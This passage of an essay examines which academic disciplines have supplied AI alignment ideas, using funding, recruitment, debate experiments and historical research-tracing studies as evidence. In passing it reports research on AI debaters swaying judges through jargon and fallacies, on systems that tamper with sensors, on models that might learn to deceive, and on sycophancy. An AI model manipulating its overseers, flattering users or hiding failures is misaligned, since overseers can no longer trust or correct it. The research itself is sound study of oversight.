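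Wentworth accepts that, under his model, the easy things could turn out to be the right things to work on. The model gives a reason to doubt that contributions followed the field's needs, but whether those needs lay elsewhere depends on arguments he leaves to other posts.

Companies can select ideas as well as people. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. One safety thinker's views rule out racing, while another's could be loosely interpreted to permit it, so the company adopts a version of the second thinker's views that is even more favorable to racing. He gives the three characters the first names of Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, but offers no records of how any company actually decided.

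He also thinks individuals avoid hard problems before any funder gets involved. His third character, Carol, notices that a system able to tamper with its sensors could make some failures undetectable. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. She then justifies this, perhaps by saying that the simpler version is useful progress or that near-term AI will solve the rest. Wentworth expects her to find another justification if someone refutes the first. This makes his claim hard to test, because a researcher with a good reason for choosing the easier problem would behave the same way.

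### The case for physicists

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. He says most newcomers in recent years came through university effective altruism clubs, whose members were largely ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, no longer gives people comparable general skill. He cares more about the level than the degree, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. After trying to train people to that level, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also like physicists who join to form a mostly separate community, so that the existing field's rewards influence them less.

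Wentworth's evidence is his own experience of how physicists respond to the hard problems, including the sort of people who attended a theory conference run by Iliad. Those people chose to attend, so their responses can't show how physicists in general would respond. Physicists have also done much of the work he criticises. For example, the former physicists Bai and Kaplan developed Constitutional AI through experiments on language models. Their employer may explain that choice of research better than their training does. If so, the case supports Wentworth's model of selection but weakens his advice to recruit physicists.

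One commenter, who had quit alignment research, called the physics claim absurd, arguing that many science degrees teach the necessary fluency and that critical thinking is a better protection against following the crowd. The commenter added that physicists working in isolation might pursue whatever interested them and arrive at a heavily qualified solution far too late. The commenter blamed funders who wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas, and suggested funding individuals long enough for their small failures to add up to something. If this worked with the field's existing researchers, the obstacle would have been the terms of funding, which recruiting from another discipline would not have changed.

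Other replies gave reasons Wentworth had left out. When MIRI in effect declared defeat, many concluded that every approach resembling agent foundations was doomed. Theorists from any academic background also have few reliable signs that they are getting closer to something useful.

If selection makes machine learning's large share after 2016 poor evidence of need, it does the same for theory's large share before 2016. The commenter who defended experiments thought theory had lasted so long partly because speculating about ideal agents is fun and running experiments is tedious. Many researchers had also joined because of game-theoretic arguments, and would have had to admit they had wasted years if they gave those arguments up.

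### Ngo on engineering and concepts

Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, criticises the same shift. In *What just happened?* he argues that very little in the papers applying RLHF to language models distinguishes them from the work of someone who foresaw the value of more capable models and had no other aim. Researchers could also find alignment reasons for projects that appealed to them for other reasons. Several worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet, partly because a model able to look things up might be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo thinks people who justify research by its expected consequences are especially prone to finding such reasons, since they can always imagine some future in which their preferred project helps.

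In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) added that the field had damaged its own concepts by fitting them to those of machine learning. Machine learning researchers used to think of goals as something designers specify through a reward function, so the idea of telling an AI what to do in ordinary language made little sense to them. The idea of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, made little sense to them either. Language models have since made both ideas familiar.

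Before then, alignment researchers had worked hard to restate their ideas in machine learning terms. Ngo's example is "goal misgeneralization", the name for when a system learns a different goal from the intended one. The name implies that there was a correct way to generalise from the training data, but he thinks correct generalisation isn't well defined. He blames Open Philanthropy and others, including his earlier self, for pressing researchers to engage with machine learning on its own terms. He credits machine learning researchers, though, with making alignment researchers more precise and better grounded in existing work. He is less sure about "out-of-context reasoning", an idea that machine learning terms seem to have helped Owain Evans and others study experimentally.

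Ngo says that almost everyone producing new and important concepts about AGI works at a distance from the part of the field with most of the money and jobs. His examples include writers who explain language models through the personas they adopt, and MIRI's former agent foundations team. The nearest thing to an exception is Jan Kulveit's group. Ngo considers its members original thinkers with closer ties to the well-funded part, but he suspects that more distance would improve their thinking. If his general claim is right, a count of papers or grants would largely reflect what funders paid for, and a short list of important concepts would be a better guide to the field's needs.

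However, Ngo both picked the examples and judged their importance. One commenter, leogao, was not convinced that the work on personas had produced anything of value, and thought its explanations looked unfalsifiable. Anthropic's interpretability team has taken up some of these ideas, which is better evidence of their value than Ngo's opinion, although a company can adopt an idea that later proves wrong.

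Commenters on an earlier post in Ngo's series questioned his regard for agent foundations. One, whom the paper on cooperation by provability logic cites for its main result, called the area an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems companies are now building. Another thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Someone replied that physics must also have looked too complicated for F = ma before Newton. That may be true, but it doesn't help predict which complicated subjects have simple theories.

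Another objection was that more capable AI was easier to produce than aligned AI, especially while systems were weak, so perhaps no available strategy would have done much better. If so, the large amount of engineering work can be explained by what researchers were able to do, without appealing to the field's needs or to bad incentives.

### Evidence of insularity

Recruitment and funding are a more plausible explanation for the shift if a small group of connected people decides who works on alignment. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes such a group. Coefficient Giving, also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A tight circle of donors close to effective altruism funds many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. In London and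 the San Francisco Bay Area, funders, researchers and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners.

These ties affect hiring even when everyone acts in good faith. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team Dovetail, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than assessing a stranger. They can affect the choice of topics too. A former OpenAI employee said the company's publication review, which dealt mostly with how a paper would look, shaped which projects people were willing to start.

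The reporting has the most evidence on interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal mechanisms, "misguided". He attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some language researchers complained that newcomers were reinventing existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained in 2024 why academics joined in anyway: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The field may still have needed this work, since people could not see how large models worked and sparse autoencoders gave them a new way to examine them. Money and need may both have drawn researchers to the topic, in which case its popularity can't show how much each contributed.

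*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures a separation between the two fields. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language, and AI safety and ethics. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. Of the papers they kept, 2,874 scored 1 (pure safety), 2,959 scored 0 (pure ethics), and 609 fell in between. They scored authors in the same way and linked coauthors, leaving out everyone with only one paper in the collection.

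Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Safety researchers chose other safety researchers for 73.5 per cent of their collaborations, and ethics researchers chose other ethics researchers for 68.2 per cent of theirs. Of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent could reach each other through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the category labels at random.

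The gap is larger than chance would produce, but some of the results are less striking than they appear. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 had a mixed record, which fits poorly with the paper's description of collaborators who work exclusively on one side. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect everyone. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1 per cent's share to zero, but it also did so in both random comparisons.

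These numbers have three further limits as evidence about needs. They start in 2020, after the shift had begun. They leave out the preprints and forum posts where much of alignment's theory appeared. Like the counts of papers by topic, they don't record anyone's discipline.

The study does support caution in interpreting small shares. If few safety researchers work with people in ethics, ethics may have contributed little to safety because hardly anyone tried to use it. But the two groups might also rarely collaborate because their problems are different, and co-authorship alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

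### What would separate the accounts

The order of events doesn't show whether the field's needs or its recruitment and funding drove the shift. Ngo dates the shift to around when OpenAI started and Open Philanthropy became active in the field, so jobs, money and promising neural networks all arrived at about the same time. Funders also act on their beliefs about what the field needs. Cotra, for example, was working at a funder when she argued that most of the necessary work was empirical. If such funders judged correctly, their choices about whom to support would have made contributions match needs.

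More useful evidence would come from researchers whose income doesn't depend on quick results. Even Christiano, the shift's main advocate, returned to mathematical theory after leading OpenAI's alignment team, though one person's career proves little. Funders could compare many researchers on long grants with similar researchers on short ones. If those on long grants more often stayed on hard theoretical problems and produced results that others used, short grants had probably been holding theory back. If they moved to experiments just as often, it would seem more likely that the shift followed the field's needs.

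Rejected applicants could provide another test. Applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the programme now accepts almost as small a proportion as Harvard. MATS could compare the later work of applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, by field of training. If physicists or economists who just missed a place, and found support elsewhere, later did better work than the machine learning applicants who just got in, then the admissions process was not selecting for the field's needs. The judges would have to be independent of MATS and unaware of who had been accepted.

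Cases where an employer withdraws could also help answer this question. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind was effectively pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. If researchers elsewhere lose interest while the questions remain open, jobs and prestige were probably sustaining much of the work, unless the researchers stopped because they were disappointed with the methods.

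If the needs account is right, machine learning has a large share because the field badly needed its methods in the years after 2016. A funder would still have to ask whether one more machine learning researcher adds much now that the field has so many. If the selection account is right, the shares mainly reflect who could enter the field and which results funders could recognise. Allocating new grants in proportion to those shares would then produce more work from the same disciplines, and the next tally would seem to confirm the choice. The selection account doesn't identify which disciplines were neglected, so Wentworth still needs a separate argument for physicists.

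Both accounts are probably partly right. Experiments became more informative, and there are credible reports, though few measurements, of funders and employers shaping what people worked on. A discipline's large share of past ideas is therefore reasonable evidence that alignment researchers could use its methods, but a small share is much weaker evidence that they could not, especially as nobody has counted the ideas researchers borrowed from other fields and then abandoned.

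## Would earlier forecasts of alignment's needs have been right?

Someone who tallied alignment's ideas by discipline at the end of 2015 could have predicted that each discipline would keep supplying the same share. A few researchers have also published opinions about which fields the work would need next. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check, although alignment's short history makes the test weak.

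### Scoring the persistence forecast

Applied to the twelve ideas described earlier, the persistence forecast gives each discipline the same share of the six ideas from 2016 on as it had of the six before. Total variation distance measures the error:

d = ½ × Σ |forecast share − actual share|,

where the sum runs over all disciplines. It is also the proportion of ideas that would have to change discipline for the forecast to come true. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that names none of the right disciplines scores 1.

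Each idea has one label for the field its concept came from and one for the field its first author trained in. Where several fields apply, only the first one listed in the earlier table counts. Decision theory and game theory count as economics. Sparse autoencoders had two teams, and their training label is neuroscience, the field Trenton Bricken trained in.

| Discipline | Concepts before 2016 | Concepts from 2016 | First authors before 2016 | First authors from 2016 |
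|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer science | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mathematics and logic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Physics | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Control theory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuroscience | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Statistics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Economics supplied three of the older concepts and one of the newer ones, and was the only discipline to supply concepts in both periods. The forecast gets one concept in six right, so d is 0.83. When classified by training, each period has three authors from computer science, one from mathematics and one from physics. The sixth author trained in philosophy in the older group and in neuroscience in the newer one, so d is 0.17.

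The forecast was therefore nearly right about researchers' training but almost entirely wrong about which fields their concepts would come from. A funder in 2015 who went by concepts would have backed economists and decision theorists, whose fields supplied only one of the next six ideas. A funder who went by training would have backed computer scientists, but "computer science" covers both Dewey's software engineering and Christiano's theoretical work. Even a correct forecast of the field's share would not have shown that experiments were about to replace proofs.

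Each period has six ideas, so relabelling one moves a share by 17 percentage points. Dewey's value learning draws on both the theory of computation and decision theory. If it counts as computer science, economics drops from 50 per cent of the older concepts to 33 per cent, and the error for concepts falls from 0.83 to 0.67. Evan Hubinger studied both mathematics and computer science, and counting him as a computer scientist doubles the error for training to 0.33. Sorting the concepts into three broad groups (social sciences and humanities, mathematical and engineering sciences, and life sciences) has a larger effect, reducing their error to 0.33.

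Chance alone could also produce a large error. If each of the ten disciplines had a 10 per cent chance of supplying the next concept both before and after 2016, two samples of six would still differ by 0.61 on average, and by 0.83 or more about one time in five. So the score for concepts is poor evidence that their sources really shifted.

A forecast should also be compared with a simple alternative, such as guessing 10 per cent for each of the ten disciplines in the table. That guess would have scored 0.40 on concepts, much better than persistence, and 0.60 on training, much worse than persistence. But making it would have required knowing the ten disciplines in advance, and few people in 2015 would have included biology.

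A proper test would need far more ideas. It would take about 93 from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in one discipline's share from 30 to 50 per cent, with the conventional 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Relabelling one idea would then move a share by only about one point, but alignment may not have had 93 distinct ideas before 2016. Reducing the average error from chance across ten equal disciplines to 0.1 would take about 290 ideas per period. Both figures assume that the ideas are independent, which they aren't, because Christiano helped to write three of the twelve.

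### Irving and Askell's call for social scientists

A stated forecast comes with reasons, so we can check both its reasons and its conclusion. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019) made one of the clearest in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Both then worked at OpenAI, where researchers were training systems on people's judgements. They argued that if people always answered questions about their values accurately, the only remaining uncertainty would be about machine learning. But people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and have a limited ability to reason. Finding out how these limitations affect a training method requires experiments on people, and most safety researchers had a machine learning background, which didn't prepare them to run these.

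They concentrated on debate between AI systems, which they expected to amplify the human judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge above some threshold of ability would reach correct answers that the judge could not have found alone, while a weaker judge would reward debaters for exploiting the judge's biases. Nobody knew whether people were above that threshold.

AI systems in 2019 could not hold a real debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. In one prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, the one pixel each debater chose. The honest player usually won in informal play, but this might not carry over to machines, because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed. A judge could expose a human liar by asking both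 players to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds.

Irving and Askell also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge chose the liar because of a misunderstanding that the honest expert never noticed. In the next, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them chose correctly. Larger studies would look for people who were unusually good at judging, much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found unusually good forecasters. Irving and Askell thought the eventual training might need thousands or tens of thousands of participants, and many social scientists to get the best information from them. OpenAI said in a statement published the same day, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), that it planned to hire social scientists to do this full time.

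Their case assumed that knowledge about people would last. "The algorithms may change; humans will not," they wrote.

#### The experiments

According to UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a call for research proposals, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano's 2020 studies of human debates at OpenAI found that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous wording or with arguments whose flaws were hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity. Later human experiments didn't use it, and UK AISI still lists a replication among its open problems.

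Language models then learned to argue much sooner than the plan had allowed for. When Filan interviewed Irving in July 2022 for *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving was leading a team at DeepMind and using language models to bring debate closer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) put model debaters before human judges. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, although the evidence came from only one domain. Irving and Askell had wanted people to stand in for machines, but within five years *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) replaced the human judge with a weaker language model.

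Researchers kept running experiments with human judges, and two from October 2026 come close to what the 2019 paper recommended. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and argued about little-known scientific developments. Roughly half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. The improvement is real, but accuracy after the debate was still not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

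Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals, another of Irving and Askell's questions. Weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Language models were less reliable as replacements for human judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

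Consultancy did not help the human judges, but this comparison may be too favourable to debate. The experimenters assigned the consultant a statement to argue for, whether it was true or false. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that such assignments can make consultancy look weaker than it is, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

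Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, examined how a debater might exploit a judge. They had language models argue over who committed the crime in a detective story, then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that might stick. Across 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2) towards the manipulated side, whether or not that side was right. None of the four tricks had a clear effect alone. They tested only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the estimate applies to manipulations chosen because they seemed likely to work.

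The questions about human judgement were real, and people are still answering them with the kind of experiment that Irving and Askell described. The evidence on the threshold idea is less clear, because human judges benefited from debate but were also swayed by style.

#### The hiring

Irving and Askell's forecast was a much worse guide to jobs. In the early 2020s, there were few jobs for people who could run human experiments alongside machine learning researchers. In July 2022, Vael Gates, who had recently finished a doctorate in computational cognitive science, published a post advising social scientists to consider direct technical research, governance, support roles or community building instead. Irving had left OpenAI by then.

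Some cognitive scientists did later find jobs in AI safety. Bridgers (2024) gave the talk *Scalable Oversight* as a cognitive scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team. Konstantinos Voudouris is a cognitive scientist on UK AISI's alignment team, and Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, is one of the institute's research directors. These appointments fall far short of the large research programme imagined in 2019. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, who organised a 2026 workshop, wrote in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that cognitive science had so far had "a limited role" in shaping leading AI systems.

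Irving has since repeated the call. In August 2025 he posted UK AISI's request for work in cognitive science, and its questions about human error draw on the 2019 paper. He also co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem* with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues. The paper argues that the properties of human judgement remain "strikingly under-examined" and identifies five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the need for expertise to check expert work.

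This record supports two opposite readings. Alignment may have needed social scientists all along and failed to employ them. The workshop's organisers cite sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, as an example of how shallow current alignment is. Better knowledge of human raters might have reduced sycophancy. Alternatively, the field may have managed without many social scientists because other shortages mattered more. Persistent calls for a discipline don't show which reading is right, particularly when the same people make them.

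Even when a forecast predicts a problem correctly, the methods used on it may come from a different discipline than expected. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability for each answer, and looks for a debate procedure that stays safe when this function is systematically wrong. This approach applies complexity theory to a problem that Irving and Askell had assigned to social science. Psychologists would still have to find out what errors people make, but a good enough procedure would require less knowledge of those errors.

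### Other calls for particular fields

Hadfield, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a tutorial, *Cross-disciplinary insights into alignment in humans and machines*, at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in December 2024. They argued that economics, law, political science and the study of cultural evolution had long dealt with aligning individuals with the good of others. Regulated markets, for example, let firms pursue their own profit while limiting the costs they impose on everyone else. So a society can align a system of agents without doing what RLHF attempts, which is to give each agent the right preferences.

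John Wentworth published his case for recruiting physicists in the same month. Both forecasts could be right, but a training programme with ten places would have to choose between them. Less than two years later, it is too early to judge either, and neither included a date by which a lack of results would count against it.

Naming more fields makes a forecast more likely to be right but less useful. *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* lists dozens of relevant disciplines, from linguistics and network theory to quantum computing. Some of them will almost certainly contribute something, but a recruiter could not use the list to rank applicants. A forecast worth scoring would name one field, the problem it should help with, a date, and the result that would show it had helped.

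Irving now looks to a wider range of disciplines. In an October 2025 keynote, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he said that alignment had received only a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches. A few ideas from new disciplines might therefore make a large difference. But he said of the Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant programme, that "we do not know which bets will pay off". The programme has £27 million to spend across many fields. OpenAI, which contributed about £5.6 million, likewise said it did not yet know which approaches would last.

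### Popper's argument

Karl Popper gave a general reason to expect such ignorance in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the course of history depends heavily on what people come to know, which nobody can predict by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the difficulty with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, this person has to describe a wheel, which amounts to inventing it.

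Recommending a field is a weaker claim than predicting a discovery, so it can be justified even though the argument seems to rule out forecasting needs that depend on discoveries nobody has made. Irving and Askell could see in 2019 that someone would have to find out how well people judge arguments, without knowing the answer. A person can often state a question, and name the people trained to investigate it, long before anyone answers it. Popper himself accepted predictions of what would happen under given conditions, and "if we train AI on human judgements, we will need to understand those judgements" is one.

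This reply is weaker when the question itself depends on a discovery. Sparse autoencoders and model organisms of misalignment both addressed problems that researchers found in large language models. A forecaster recommending neuroscience or biology for these purposes in 2015 would have had to foresee the models, and also that their neurons would be hard to interpret or that they might learn to deceive. The forecaster could have recommended neuroscience for some other reason and been right by luck.

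Forecasts should therefore last longer when they rest on something that already exists and will remain. Human psychology is a good candidate because it changes slowly, but developers can change how much their methods rely on it. Constitutional AI replaced some human ratings with a model's own judgements, and replacing more of them would reduce the need for social scientists. The mixed results for weaker AI judges are a reason to doubt that developers can safely take this very far.

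### How long a forecast must last

A forecast can only guide training if the need lasts until the trainee is ready to work, and then long enough to justify the training. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance each year that alignment stops needing more people from a given field. The chance that the need lasts t years is then 0.9^t, or 90 per cent for one year and 39 per cent for nine. Over five years of work, someone who retrained for one year can expect the need to exist for about 3.3 years, while someone who trained for nine can expect only about 1.4.

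A forecaster may be right about a field and still send people into it at the wrong time. A student who read MIRI's research agenda in 2014 and started a six-year doctorate in mathematical logic would have graduated in 2020, after OpenAI researchers had begun applying RLHF to language models. A student who read Irving and Askell in 2019 and started an equally long doctorate in cognitive science would have graduated in 2025, the year UK AISI published its call for cognitive scientists, but would have found few openings if they had finished in 2022.

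General skills carry less of this risk. Someone who can design a sound experiment on people could study debate, sycophancy or how well human auditors catch a misbehaving AI. But expertise in one debate procedure may lose its value when a better one appears.

Long training is riskier if AI advances quickly. Resolution, a new non-profit, says artificial superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. A student who believes this has little reason to begin a doctorate for the sake of alignment, even if the advice about which discipline to study is accurate.

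Recruiters can avoid much of the problem by hiring people who have already trained for other reasons. Before she joined Google DeepMind, Bridgers studied how people learn to exploit loopholes, such as the child who is told to leave nothing on the floor and piles every toy on the bed. Nobody had to predict years in advance that alignment research would need this expertise. As long as other disciplines keep training people for their own purposes, recruiters only need to forecast what alignment research will need during the retraining and the work that follows.

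## What happened when research funders planned from the origins of past advances?

In the 1960s and 1970s, officials and scientists in the United States traced important advances back to their origins to help decide what research to fund. They mostly asked whether the advances came from undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge, or from research aimed at a practical problem. A funder who relies on a disciplinary tally sorts ideas by field instead, but also infers shares of future funding from shares of past credit.

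### Project Hindsight

Harold Brown, the US Defense Department's director of research and engineering, formally set up Project Hindsight in July 1965. He wanted to know which management practices made research useful and how much the department's own research had improved its weapons. His deputy Chalmers Sherwin supervised the project, and Raymond Isenson, an army colonel, directed it.

Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two sea mines, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision scope. Where they could, they compared each system with an older one that did a similar job, and looked for science or technology that the older one lacked. They asked the engineers who had used a new idea where it came from, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached the originator. They counted "events", each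 made up of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

The teams had about three months per system and concentrated on work done since 1945. They documented 710 events, and Isenson estimated that a more exhaustive search might have found two or three times as many. He classified 91 per cent of the events as research in technology rather than science in the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). Sherwin reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 per cent of events, and that only 0.3 per cent, which would be about two of the 710, came from undirected science.

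Isenson also checked whether different investigators would get the same result. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately, and one investigated almost 40 per cent more events than the other. The longer list included about 90 per cent of the events on the shorter one, and the shares of events by funder and by type of laboratory were essentially the same. This suggests that teams following the same rules would agree, though the rules themselves could be wrong.

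*From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) links Hindsight to a fashion in the United States for contract and commissioned research. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1966 that the time had come "to zero in on the targets". The Defense Department's conclusion was milder, and it said in the final report that it remained strongly committed to basic research.

### Why TRACES found the opposite

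The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research and so had a stake in the answer, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (a material used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping short-lived molecules for study). It sorts the key events behind each into nonmission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. About 70 per cent of the events were nonmission research, which peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

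Two careful teams could disagree this much because they look back over different periods. Suppose, for example, that an innovation depends on 100 pieces of work, 60 undirected and 40 directed, and that 10 of the undirected pieces and 36 of the directed ones happened in the last 20 years. A team that counts all the work would find that 60 per cent of it was undirected, while a team that counts only the last 20 years would find 10 pieces out of 46, or 22 per cent.

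The IIT researchers followed some events back to the 1850s, while the Hindsight teams usually stopped at 1945. Development of one of the Hindsight missiles, the Hound Dog, began in 1956, so the teams had only 11 years of earlier research to search. Yet Isenson reported that undirected research could take 20 years or more to reach a weapon. The comparison with older systems also excluded any knowledge that both systems used. Isenson noted that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, those uses would have far outnumbered the recent events.

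The results also depended on what each team counted as an event. Hindsight's definition included small engineering steps, such as a new manufacturing technique or the first working version of a component. Splitting each of the 36 recent directed pieces in the example into three such steps lowers the undirected share from 22 per cent to 8 per cent. People could also reasonably disagree about whether some research was directed. According to Isenson, most of the research on transistors and information theory was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew exactly what design engineers needed.

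The two teams also chose different kinds of success. Most of Hindsight's systems were better versions of equipment the armed forces already had. The contraceptive pill and the video recorder, which TRACES studied, were much newer kinds of product, so they were more likely to have depended on recent science. Hindsight was therefore better evidence about improving an existing technology over a decade or two, while TRACES was better evidence about where new technologies come from.

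In Hindsight's timelines, events became rarer more than about five years before a system's development, which suggests that its short time window left out little. But old events would also look rare if people had forgotten them, or if the older system had already used the results. The decline also gives no evidence about the years before 1945, when much of the undirected research would have been done.

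These choices would affect a tally of alignment ideas. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, 27 years after neuroscientists published the underlying work on sparse coding. If the tally went back only 20 years, the method would probably count as machine learning rather than neuroscience. RLHF could count as one event with a source in statistics, or as several if the reward model, the training algorithm and the adaptation to language models each counted separately. Most of the extra events would go to machine learning. Someone who started from the methods behind today's commercial assistants would include RLHF and Constitutional AI, but might leave out instrumental convergence, which shaped what researchers worried about but didn't become part of a product.

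### Comroe and Dripps

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps doubted that lessons from weapons research applied to medicine, and in 1976 they published a study in *Science* on the research behind advances in treating heart and lung disease. According to Grant and colleagues, 40 physicians suggested advances from the previous 30 years, and another 40 to 50 specialists voted for the most important. The top ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio.

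With the help of consultants, Comroe and Dripps listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had needed. Those for open-heart surgery included blood typing, anticoagulants and the machine that replaces the heart and lungs during an operation. They then examined about 4,000 articles and selected 529 as key because each had either changed the direction of later research or reported something essential to an advance. Of these, 41 per cent had no clinical aim when written, and 62 per cent reported basic research.

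Comroe and Dripps's figure of 62 per cent is higher than Hindsight's 0.3 per cent because they called research basic whenever the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an observation, even in a study of a particular disease. Basic research without a clinical aim, which is closer to Hindsight's category of undirected research, made up only 37 per cent of their classifications, so comparing the 62 and 0.3 per cent figures exaggerates the disagreement.

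The overall share of key articles with no clinical aim also depended on which advances the specialists voted for. The share was only 16 per cent for polio, compared with 56 per cent for new diagnostic methods. A different group of specialists could have chosen other advances and changed the overall share, even if every article were classified the same way.

Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, called the study unscientific. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the first 40 physicians, how many people did not reply, or how they counted the votes. Smith wanted bigger and better studies. Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to provide one by repeating the method in neonatal intensive care, the treatment of very ill or premature newborns.

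Grant, Green and Mason had difficulty defining "essential". A strict definition gave much the same history for every advance, from a basic discovery through animal and human trials to clinical practice, while a looser one kept bringing in other fields. For example, doctors had known for some time that giving steroids to women at risk of premature birth could help the baby's lungs, but the treatment became widespread only after statisticians and clinicians combined the results of earlier trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential to an advance in newborn care. Grant, Green and Mason also found no systematic way to decide which papers were key, and concluded that the original study was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

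They devised another count instead. After surveying British neonatal staff, they chose five advances, including mechanical ventilation and replacement surfactant, a substance that keeps premature babies' lungs from collapsing. They found papers on each advance from 1995 to 1999, took the 5 per cent of references that those papers cited most often, and repeated this step twice. The resulting four generations of papers usually spanned about 17 years. They classified the papers by journal and reported that between 2 and 21 per cent of the research behind the advances was basic.

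The new figures don't show that Comroe and Dripps had exaggerated. A study of a disease mechanism in a clinical journal would count as basic under the old method and clinical under the new one. More than a third of the papers also appeared in unclassified journals. In the oldest generation of papers on replacement surfactant, 45 of 215 (21 per cent) were basic, but 99 were unclassified, and 39 per cent of the remaining 116 were basic. The basic share also depended on the time window, since only 8 per cent of the newest generation was basic. Grant and colleagues warned readers not to over-interpret the results.

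| Study | Successes it started from | What it counted | How far back | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight (Sherwin and Isenson, in *Project Hindsight*, 1967) | 20 military systems | 710 research events | Mostly to 1945 | 0.3 per cent undirected science |
| TRACES | 5 innovations | Key research and development events | To the 1850s | About 70 per cent nonmission research |
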